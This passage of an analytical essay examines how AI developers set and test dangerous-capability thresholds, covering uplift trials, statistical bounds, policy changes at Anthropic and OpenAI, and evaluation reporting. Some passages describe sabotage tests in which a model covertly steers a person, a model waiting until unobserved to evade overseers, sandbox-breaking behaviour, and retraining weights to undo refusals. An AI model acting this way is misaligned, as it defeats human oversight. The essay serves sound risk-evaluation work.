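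Governments have mostly told developers to set thresholds without saying where they should be. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, but each large developer writes and publishes its own capability thresholds. Developers can sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with EU law. Those that sign agree to define their own measurable levels of risk, leave a safety margin, and test models with elicitation that matches what realistic misusers could manage.

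In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit these two sets of rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its decisions. The new document includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" in the risk from hacking. A model could do that by coaching beginners, long before it could attack a well-defended system alone. OpenAI therefore has two descriptions of dangerous hacking ability, one based on help to people and the other based largely on automation, and a model could meet the first without meeting the second.

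### Numbers that Anthropic abandoned

Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy had more numbers. It mentioned using 1% of computing power for elicitation and required a 6× buffer in effective training computation, so that developers would be warned well before a model reached a threshold. Suppose a model scores 30% on a proxy test with a limit of 50%, and each doubling of effective training computation adds 8 points. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, which would add about 21 points and put the model just over the limit, so the developer would already have to treat the current model as too close to the threshold.

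Anthropic replaced both numbers with general requirements to match the effort expected of attackers and to estimate informally how further scaling would change the results. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise buffer. Anthropic (2026) also admits that it had not fully followed the old rules. Some tests left out basic elicitation, such as making several attempts and keeping the best, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic considered the resulting risk minimal.

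A buffer is of little use if nobody can measure it, but because the old policy contained a number, Anthropic could recognise and report that it had fallen short. It's much harder to show that a developer has failed to match the "expected efforts" of attackers.

The burden of proof has also changed. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep its existing safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so doubt was a reason for stronger safeguards. This rule became difficult to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating research, but said that ruling it out required judgements "more subjective than we would like", so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, a rewritten policy took effect, under which Anthropic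 reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic must still assess the overall risk, but no longer has to show that a model is far from a threshold.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, specialists draft a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and what to do about the model. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models reduce the risk Anthropic's model adds.

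Anthropic must have a report reviewed externally if it is heavily redacted and covers a model that the company has concluded is past the automated research threshold. Anthropic's own conclusion therefore helps determine whether outsiders have to check its work, although the trust can also request a review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly complete version of the report. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

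### Measuring uplift

Thresholds such as CB-1 concern a person and a model together, so testing the model alone can't settle whether it has reached them. Evaluators have to estimate uplift, the improvement in what people can do with the model compared with their other resources. If q₁ is the share of people who succeed with the model and q₀ the share who succeed without it, uplift can be expressed as

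difference = q₁ − q₀

ratio = q₁ / q₀

If people would eventually succeed with or without the model, evaluators can instead measure the time it saves, T₀ − T₁, where T₀ is the time the task takes without the model and T₁ is the time it takes with the model.

These measures can rank the same two groups differently, as in this invented example.

| Group | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes |
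|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 novices | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3.0 | 20 |
| 10 experts | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 1.3 | 2 |

The model seems to help novices more if we compare ratios, and experts more if we compare differences. A government worried about the total number of attacks would look at the last column, which multiplies the difference by the size of the group. Evaluators would be most worried when nobody succeeds without the model, but the ratio is undefined in that case.

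Time saved matters mainly when it changes what someone can achieve. An attacker who needs 10 days instead of 30 may not benefit much if they have a year and need only one result. But if attempts often fail, the saved time is more useful because the attacker can try three times as often.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, estimated how much time the model saved. The blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* from the model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. Teams used the model on two research scenarios, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. If we count 16 hours as two working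 days, the model saved about 13 days and made the teams 7.5 times as fast.

These figures are opinions, because no group attempted the scenarios without the model. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A team that produces an unworkable plan in two days instead of 15 saves time but may be no closer to a weapon.

### A trial with 153 novices

A randomised trial can measure uplift more reliably because chance decides who gets the model, so the people who get it are not systematically more skilled. In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to do biology laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and the rest with only the internet. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

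These percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. The uplift was −1.4 percentage points as a difference and 0.79 as a ratio, but one more success in the group with the models would have made the two success rates almost equal. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about −10 to +7 points for the difference and from about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio. The trial is therefore compatible with the models making success much less likely or nearly three times as likely.

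More people complete a single task than the whole sequence, so results for the separate tasks contain more information. From those results, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the models may have made no difference, but even a modest effect could matter in a longer project. If a project consisted of three independent tasks on which success is rare, and a model multiplied the success rate on each by 1.4, the chance of completing all three would be 2.7 times as high. At the ends of the interval, that factor would be 0.4 and 18.

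The upper end of the interval for the success rate of novices with the models is about 13%, so models from mid-2025 did not enable most such people to complete the sequence under these conditions, which is useful evidence about CB-1. But the trial can't exclude a difference of 7 percentage points, which would matter to a developer worried about a thousand determined novices because it would mean 70 additional successes.

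A larger trial could exclude smaller effects. If the models really made no difference and the success rate was 6.6%, researchers would need about 460 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate. They could use fewer people by choosing a task on which more people succeed, but that task might be less like the hazardous one.

A trial of this size could not have shown whether a well-funded team of specialists would benefit, so the result has little bearing on CB-2. It also can't show how well later models would help the same novices. Recruiting people and running laboratory work takes months, and developers release new models in that time, so a developer deciding whether to release a model will usually have to extrapolate from a trial of an older one.

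### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI took several weeks to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. On 7 August 2026, before the model's release, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI assigned the model to the Critical level in September.

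"Cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than "has reached" because it only requires a confidence interval that includes the limit. OpenAI was right to act on the weaker claim. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, so waiting for certainty would have left Astra without safeguards it might already have needed.

The phrase is hard to interpret without a standard of proof. No finite test can exclude every chance of success, so whether an evaluator can rule out a capability depends on how much evidence they require. Readers therefore need to know how likely OpenAI thought it was that Astra had reached the level. The same phrase could describe a 5% chance or a 50% chance, which might call for different safeguards.

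The definition of Critical also requires judgement. A test can show that a model broke into some systems, but someone still has to decide whether those systems were well defended enough and how many count as "many". This may explain the need for the experts' assessments as much as any shortage of test results does.

Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for hacking, though Anthropic still assesses it in its system cards. According to thezvi, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached a tier for models that can run whole operations alone and develop new methods of attack as they go. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, while Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off. These are impressive results on an easily scored task, but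 finding a known type of flaw is only part of an attack. As thezvi points out, Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have changed its verdict.

### Why Opus 5.5 was CB-1 but not CB-2

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 classified the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5's results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. It also shared several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to decide Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2, because they limited how well the model could replace a rare expert. The summary doesn't give a score that would have put Opus 5.5 over the CB-2 threshold.

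The decision therefore relied on an earlier one about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model had also placed it below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". That uncertainty applies to Opus 5.5 too, since the two models were about equally capable.

It is sensible to look for disqualifying weaknesses when judging whether a model can replace an expert. If nobody could do the job without a particular skill, a model that lacks it can't do the job alone, however well it does on other tests. But CB-2 describes a model working with a team of trained scientists, who may be able to make up for what it lacks. The later card for Mythos 5.2 reports that the model cites research that is only superficially relevant and overestimates how original small variations are. A good scientist could probably correct the first problem. The second may be harder to correct, because the team would want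 a leading specialist largely to judge which ideas are new and worth pursuing.

Comparing each model with the previous one also makes it easy to miss gradual change. If ten models in a row were each 15% better than the one before, none would look like a major advance, but the last would be four times as good as the model that preceded the first. The graders estimated that the work the teams did with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4 working days without it. For Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released about seven weeks later, the estimate was 15 days. Even thezvi, who agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, doubted that this way of testing would reveal in advance when a model did.

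Anthropic had also changed the definition of CB-2 in May. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the earlier version covered models that could significantly help people develop new weapons, whereas the new one covers only models that can replace scarce experts. Anthropic said the revision better reflected the threat it was concerned about, but thezvi considers it a weakening of the policy, because a lack of leading specialists may not be the only obstacle to a new weapon. The new definition is harder to meet, since a model can help significantly without being able to replace an expert. One argument for the change is that "significantly help" could describe a model that was merely good at finding and summarising research, and a threshold that nearly every leading model passed would not help anyone decide which ones need more protection.

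The verdict may have made little difference to the safeguards on Opus 5.5. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, the general-use versions of its most capable models. Under its policy, Anthropic mainly plans to apply protections at least as strong as the existing ones to more kinds of use when a model reaches CB-2. If the safeguards work, adding them before a model clearly needs them reduces the harm from a mistaken verdict.

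### When progress has almost doubled

The threshold for automated research is numerical, but Anthropic still had trouble deciding whether it had been reached. The system card for Opus 5.5 reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and described outside testing as consistent with this. METR (2026), an outside tester, had ten business days of access to the model and tested its capabilities on five tasks. METR also said it had not intended to verify compliance with any particular threshold, so its findings give only limited support to Anthropic's conclusion.

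Anthropic's policy counts the pace of progress instead of its staff's productivity, and the two can differ widely. In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. The two figures are compatible, partly because self-reports can be too high and partly because faster researchers may still have to wait for experiments to run.

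In the system card for Mythos 5.2, published a few days later and quoted by thezvi, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.88 (interval 1.62 to 2.28). The estimate reached 2 in 32 of the 100 times that Anthropic refitted the data. Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold, but was uncertain. The next day, the company stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, considers the statements compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

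Whether the threshold counts as met depends on the standard of proof. If Anthropic had to rule out a doubling, it would have to treat the threshold as met whenever the interval includes 2. If it only had to decide which was more likely, 68 refits out of 100 would favour "not met". The policy also applies when Anthropic expects a doubling, so the company can reach the threshold before measuring one. thezvi argues that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 itself as over the threshold, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who also thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

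METR also had doubts about an earlier verdict. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's July revision clarified that AI could double the pace of research without meeting the threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former rate without AI, and AI doubles it. The uplift ratio is 2, but the overall pace hasn't changed, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement, and a steady overall pace suggests progress may well remain steady. Measuring the overall pace is a reasonable way to forecast the near future, but it could hide how much the company's research has come to depend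 on AI. If the causes of the slowdown disappeared, progress could suddenly double.

Crossing the threshold does not automatically require Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company commits to delaying development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that its models are safe, or if all competitors with similarly capable models have made such a case and Anthropic has not matched their protections. It also reserves the right to pause in other circumstances. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development.

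## Do the measures agree about the same model, and where should the line be drawn?

A developer has to choose a measure before setting a numerical threshold. The choice matters because different measures can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Three models and ten tasks

Suppose an evaluator tests three models on ten equally harmful tasks. Each attempt costs $2, including checking whether it worked. Model A succeeds in 5% of attempts at each task. Model B succeeds in 50% of attempts at one task and never at the other nine. Model C refuses every request as released, but after $5,000 of further training it succeeds in 60% of attempts at each task.

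The table describes the models as released, except that the costs for C include the training. It assumes that A and B always try.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Success rate when the model tries | 5% | 5% | Undefined |
| Average chance of at least one success in 50 attempts | 92% | 10% | 0% |
| Average chance of three successes in a row | 0.01% | 1.25% | 0% |
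| Share of tasks on which at least half of attempts succeed | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Changes needed to reach a 5% success rate on some task | None | None | One |
| Average cost of a first success at a given task | $40 | $4 for one task, impossible for nine | About $5,003 |
| Average cost of 1,000 successes at a given task | $40,000 | $4,000 for one task, impossible for nine | About $8,333 |

A and B have the same average success rate because the average doesn't depend on how the successes are spread across the tasks. With 50 attempts at each of the ten tasks, A will probably complete about nine of them. B will complete the one task it can do and fail all 450 attempts at the others.

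B scores higher when a user needs three successes in a row. The chance of that is 1 in 8,000 at a 5% success rate and 1 in 8 at 50%, so B's one strong task outweighs A's ten weak ones. B also scores higher on the share of tasks completed at least half the time, because none of A's ten weak tasks reaches that threshold.

B's low score over 50 attempts is reassuring only if the attacker needs to complete one particular task. An attacker who would settle for any of the ten could make five attempts at each. The chance of at least one success would still be 92% with A, but it would be 97% with B.

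With A, n successes cost 40n dollars on average. With C they cost 5,000 + 3.33n dollars, so C is cheaper from about 137 successes on. An attacker with one target would choose A, and one with hundreds of targets would pay to train C. That training requires access to the weights, so a developer that keeps them secure can treat C as the safest of the three as long as its refusals hold. If the developer publishes the weights, C may be the most dangerous, even though it scores zero on half of the measures in the table.

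### From tolerated harm to a success rate

The threshold will be less arbitrary if the developer works back to it from the harm it is willing to tolerate. If people will make N attempts at a hazardous task and each succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successes is Np. To keep that number below a tolerated level T, the success rate has to satisfy

p < T/N

T can be less than one. If N is 10,000 and T is 0.1, which means roughly a 10% chance that anyone succeeds, the limit is 1 in 100,000. For a minor fraud, a developer might tolerate 50 successes, which with the same N gives a limit of 1 in 200. T can also be calculated from the damage a developer would accept. If a success causes $10 million of damage on average and the developer would accept an expected loss of $1 million a year, T is 0.1 a year.

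Model A would produce 500 successes in 10,000 attempts, which is 5,000 times the stricter limit. Model C would pass any test of the released model, however long, but that doesn't make it safe to publish. If ten of the 10,000 attempts used a retrained copy of it, those ten would produce six successes on average, or 60 times the stricter limit. An evaluator therefore has to estimate how many attempts people will make with each version of the model and add up the expected successes.

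*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for stating the tolerable risk directly. For example, a developer might require that a model not raise the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. Most developers instead set thresholds for capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these don't express how likely or severe the harm would be.

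*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses expected harm to connect the two kinds of threshold. For each route to harm, it multiplies attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success. It then subtracts the harm that would happen without AI. A further factor accounts for how the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for a public interface, less for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for published weights. If publishing the weights multiplied the harm by five, the limit of 1 in 100,000 would tighten to 1 in 500,000.

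This calculation includes changes in the number of attempts, which a success rate leaves out. Suppose that without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some attack and succeed in 1% of them, for 10 successes. With a model, they make 3,000 attempts and succeed in 2%, for 60 successes. An evaluator who measured the higher success rate but assumed the same number of attempts would predict only 20. A model could therefore do a lot of harm by making attacks cheaper to launch, even if it didn't improve an attempt's chance of success.

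The inputs are very uncertain, and Anterola and colleagues describe their own as illustrative. They use an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. A rule that allowed a model to add 1% to the total would permit $5 billion of extra damage using the $500 billion estimate, but $166 million using the FBI figure. For biological weapons, they conclude that there is too little evidence to support any numerical limit.

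### What can replace 300,000 attempts

By the rule of three, it takes about 300,000 attempts with no successes to show directly that a success rate is below 1 in 100,000. That would cost $600,000 at $2 an attempt, or $3 million at $10, the average cost of AISI's long hacking runs. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), established methods can't give high-confidence assurance about a model's worst-case risks, and most evaluations tend to underestimate them. Evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence, which is reliable only if its assumptions hold.

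One option is to test the model on an easier task. If doing the hazardous task requires being able to do the easier one, a model's success rate on the hazardous task can't be higher than its rate on the easier one. But 300 straight failures at the easier task only show that the model's success rate on that task is below 1%. To conclude that its rate on the hazardous task is below 1 in 100,000, the evaluator has to assume, without evidence from the test, that a model that managed the easier task would complete the rest at most once in 1,000 times.

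An easy test also stops being reassuring once a model passes it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, therefore proposes preparing "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run. In one example, a model has to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task that is as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on good practice, accepts easier tests as long as the developer is running the full evaluation well by the time a model crosses the danger threshold. To do that, the developer needs some idea of when the model will cross it.

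Another option is to extrapolate from a small test, as Jones and colleagues did. They also forecast the chance of at least one success over many requests, which is close to what T limits. Their forecasts from 1,000 requests were typically wrong by a factor of about 20. An evaluator allowing for an error that large would need a forecast of 1 in 200 to support a limit of 1 in 10. The method also doesn't cover attackers who adapt their requests to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with real requests once people are using the model, but that would help only if the developer could still withdraw the model.

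The evaluator can also argue that the model can't do one of the necessary steps, which would make the whole attack impossible. Testing can't prove this, because 100 failures in 100 attempts still leave a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the step's success rate. If the model failed all 100 attempts at each of four necessary steps, multiplying the bounds would put the success rate of the whole attack below 1 in a million after only 400 attempts. But four independent 95% bounds may all hold only about 81% of the time, so the combined bound is less certain than any one of them.

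This argument also assumes that the attacker has to get through all four steps in a single run. If the model succeeded 3% of the time at each step, someone who could check each step and save their progress would need only about 133 attempts in total, on average. A model that never succeeds at a step one way may also succeed 20% of the time another way. The attacker could also get past the step with help from a colleague, a purchased tool or a different model, so anyone making this argument should specify what help they are ruling out.

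### From a test score to an amount of harm

Several researchers have tried to translate test scores into risk. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about tests he and colleagues developed at Anthropic, Duvenaud (2024) describes how hard it is to combine separate scores. A threshold for hacking might have to specify levels of technical skill, planning and manipulation, and the team couldn't defend any particular combination. They turned instead to tests of sabotage in fairly realistic settings. In one, the model has to steer a person towards a bad decision without arousing suspicion. The team gathered statistics on single interactions, used them to simulate hundreds of thousands of interactions over a year, and worked back from the results to a threshold.

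Simulating a whole year can change the threshold because people may respond to what they notice. Suppose that 1% of a model's sabotage attempts succeed unnoticed, overseers catch 5%, and the rest have no effect. In 10,000 attempts, 100 would succeed. But if the developer withdraws the model the first time an overseer catches it, the average number of successes before then is 1/5, or 0.2, however many attempts the model might have made. To lower the average to 0.1, overseers would have to catch attempts ten times as often as attempts succeed. The calculation fails if the model waits until nobody is watching. Duvenaud says that evaluators would like to measure this kind of patience, and that the new tests still don't settle where the thresholds should be.

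Other researchers ask experts to translate benchmark results into estimates of real-world risk. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, told cybersecurity experts the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve in a hacking test. The experts then estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed at one stage of an attack. The chance was 25% without a model, and the experts put it at 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with one that could solve the hardest tasks. These figures come from only five experts, because two others misinterpreted the question. The experts also disagreed about whether success at self-contained puzzles reveals much about real attacks.

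The question also didn't specify whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, or in one attempt or several. Murray and colleagues noticed that the experts were making slightly different assumptions when they answered. Model A has about a 60% chance of solving none of the ten tasks with one attempt at each, but it will probably solve nearly all of them with 50 attempts at each. Two experts could therefore give very different estimates for A only because they interpreted "can" differently.

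Murray, Quarks and colleagues extended this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). For each, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage per success, and combined the four into an expected annual loss. They judged the AI's ability by the hardest test task it could complete in one attempt. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), relies on expert judgement because no direct mapping from capabilities to risk is available.

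In seven of the nine cases, the leading AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across all the cases, so a threshold based only on the chance of success would miss a large part of the risk. Most of the estimates came from language models acting as experts. In the one case that human experts also assessed, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, which seems right given that disagreement.

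Forecasts for biology link test results directly to the chance of a catastrophe. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The difference is about 1,200 expected deaths a year.

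In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked a similar question about the trial in which 153 novices did laboratory tasks. They had 77 experts and experienced forecasters estimate the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3% if about 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did.

A government could derive a threshold from these answers. If it would tolerate a 0.1-percentage-point increase in risk, a straight line between the first two estimates puts the limit at a success rate of about 10% for novices. But before the forecasters knew the trial's results, a quarter of them put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. Their estimates moved closer together after they saw those results and one another's forecasts,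 but the limit still depends heavily on whose judgement the government trusts.

Trials with human participants are too slow to repeat for every model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using earlier trials to learn how test scores predict uplift, then estimating the uplift from a new model's scores. Evaluators would run further trials only as spot checks or when a prediction crossed the threshold. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a simpler procedure, in which the evaluator plots a model's success rate at each level of difficulty and derives a capability level from the curve. If our ten tasks were equally difficult, A and B would be at the same point on that curve, so the evaluator would also need to check the results for each task.

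### False alarms and misses

The costs of mistakes determine how cautious a threshold should be. Suppose a developer would lose F by adding safeguards that turned out to be unnecessary, and that omitting safeguards that were needed would cause harm worth M. Adding them is worthwhile on average when the probability that the model is dangerous is above

F / (F + M)

That probability is 1% if F is $10 million and M is $990 million, but 20% if M is $40 million. A developer that considers only its own losses will set the threshold too high, because most of M falls on other people.

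False alarms can also delay useful models and obstruct legitimate research in biology and security, and repeated ones may lead people to dismiss a real alarm. Parry and colleagues provide an example of how a false alarm might happen. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices to succeed with AI, but only 5.2% did. A developer that relied on the forecast would have put the outbreak risk at roughly 0.7% instead of 0.3%.

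Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, use a theoretical model to estimate how often tests would miss a dangerous AI system. They place every system on a single scale of danger and assume that tests detect each level at a certain rate, r. If the threshold is y* and the system's true level is y, the chance that no test detects the crossing is

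exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from y* to y

Only tests for levels between the threshold and the system's true level can reveal that the system has crossed the threshold. Suppose the threshold is at level 5, the system is at level 10, and the detection rate is 0.5 at every level. The chance that testing misses the crossing is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. If the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, because evaluators haven't built tests for greater dangers, the chance of a miss rises to about 41%. If the threshold is also above level 6, where there are few tests, the chance of a miss can exceed 80%. A developer that spends its whole budget on tests below the threshold may therefore track a model's progress well and still fail to notice when the model becomes dangerous.

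Bova and colleagues assume that tests never produce false alarms, so their model can't show how to balance the two kinds of mistake. They also say they can't yet derive detection rates from real evaluations. Even so, they sensibly recommend dividing the budget between tests near the level of current models and tests for greater dangers.

In its 2024 guidance, METR recommends testing in two stages to limit the cost of false alarms. The initial evaluation uses a very cautious threshold. If a model crosses it, the developer should usually pause and run better tests before paying for expensive safeguards. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. A cautious first test flags 49 of them, along with 380 of the 950 safe ones. A second test of the flagged models correctly identifies 90% of each kind. This cuts the false alarms from 380 to 38 but increases the number of dangerous models missed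 from one to about six. Avoiding 342 false alarms is worth five extra misses only if a miss costs less than about 68 times as much as a false alarm. With the $10 million and $990 million above, a miss costs 99 times as much, so the second test would have to be more accurate.

METR also warns that a developer under pressure could design the second test to get the result it wants. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that developers should agree on a capability threshold when they design the evaluation, not when they look at its results. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says a threshold should be specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Few of the thresholds now in use would meet that standard.

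*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that total risk can also grow unnoticed if each developer compares its model only with the latest available models. Fixing the baseline at a specific date, as Anthropic does for CB-2, avoids this.

For the worst harms, the limit should come from T/N, and the upper confidence bound on the success rate should fall below it. Very few tests will be large enough to show this directly. When a test is too small, the developer should either add safeguards as though the model had the ability or publish the indirect argument that it doesn't, stating every assumption. For harms that are less severe and easier to reverse, a central estimate of the success rate may be a reasonable basis for the decision.

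### What an evaluation should report

"Ten successes in 200 attempts" could describe either A or B. If the evaluator also reports that the 200 attempts were 20 at each of the ten tasks, and that all ten successes came from one task, readers can tell that the model resembles B. To let readers apply any of the measures, an evaluation should report:

- the exact version of the model, the date, and whether the test included the developer's filters and other safeguards;
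- each task, its success condition, and the reasons for thinking that it resembles the hazardous task or is a necessary part of it;
- every set-up, including the prompt, sampling settings, tools, scaffold, and limits on time and tokens, along with how far it departs from ordinary use;
- the number of attempts and successes for each task in each set-up, including set-ups that failed;
- the number of attempts in which the model tried, the rule for identifying a try, and how the evaluator scored refusals and cheating;
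- the success rate at each step, if the task has steps, and whether a user could save progress between them;
- the cost of an attempt and of checking it, who could do the checking, and how often the check gives the wrong answer;
- the money, time, skill and computation spent on elicitation, the methods that didn't work, and whether the score was still rising at the end;
- how well people do without the model, with other available models, or by random guessing;
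- the threshold, when the developer set it, the number of attempts and the tolerated harm behind it, and the confidence required to conclude that the model is below it.

Publishing all of this, especially the prompts that worked, could help an attacker. The evaluator can publish the counts and costs but share the prompts only with a government institute or another trusted tester, who can then repeat the test.
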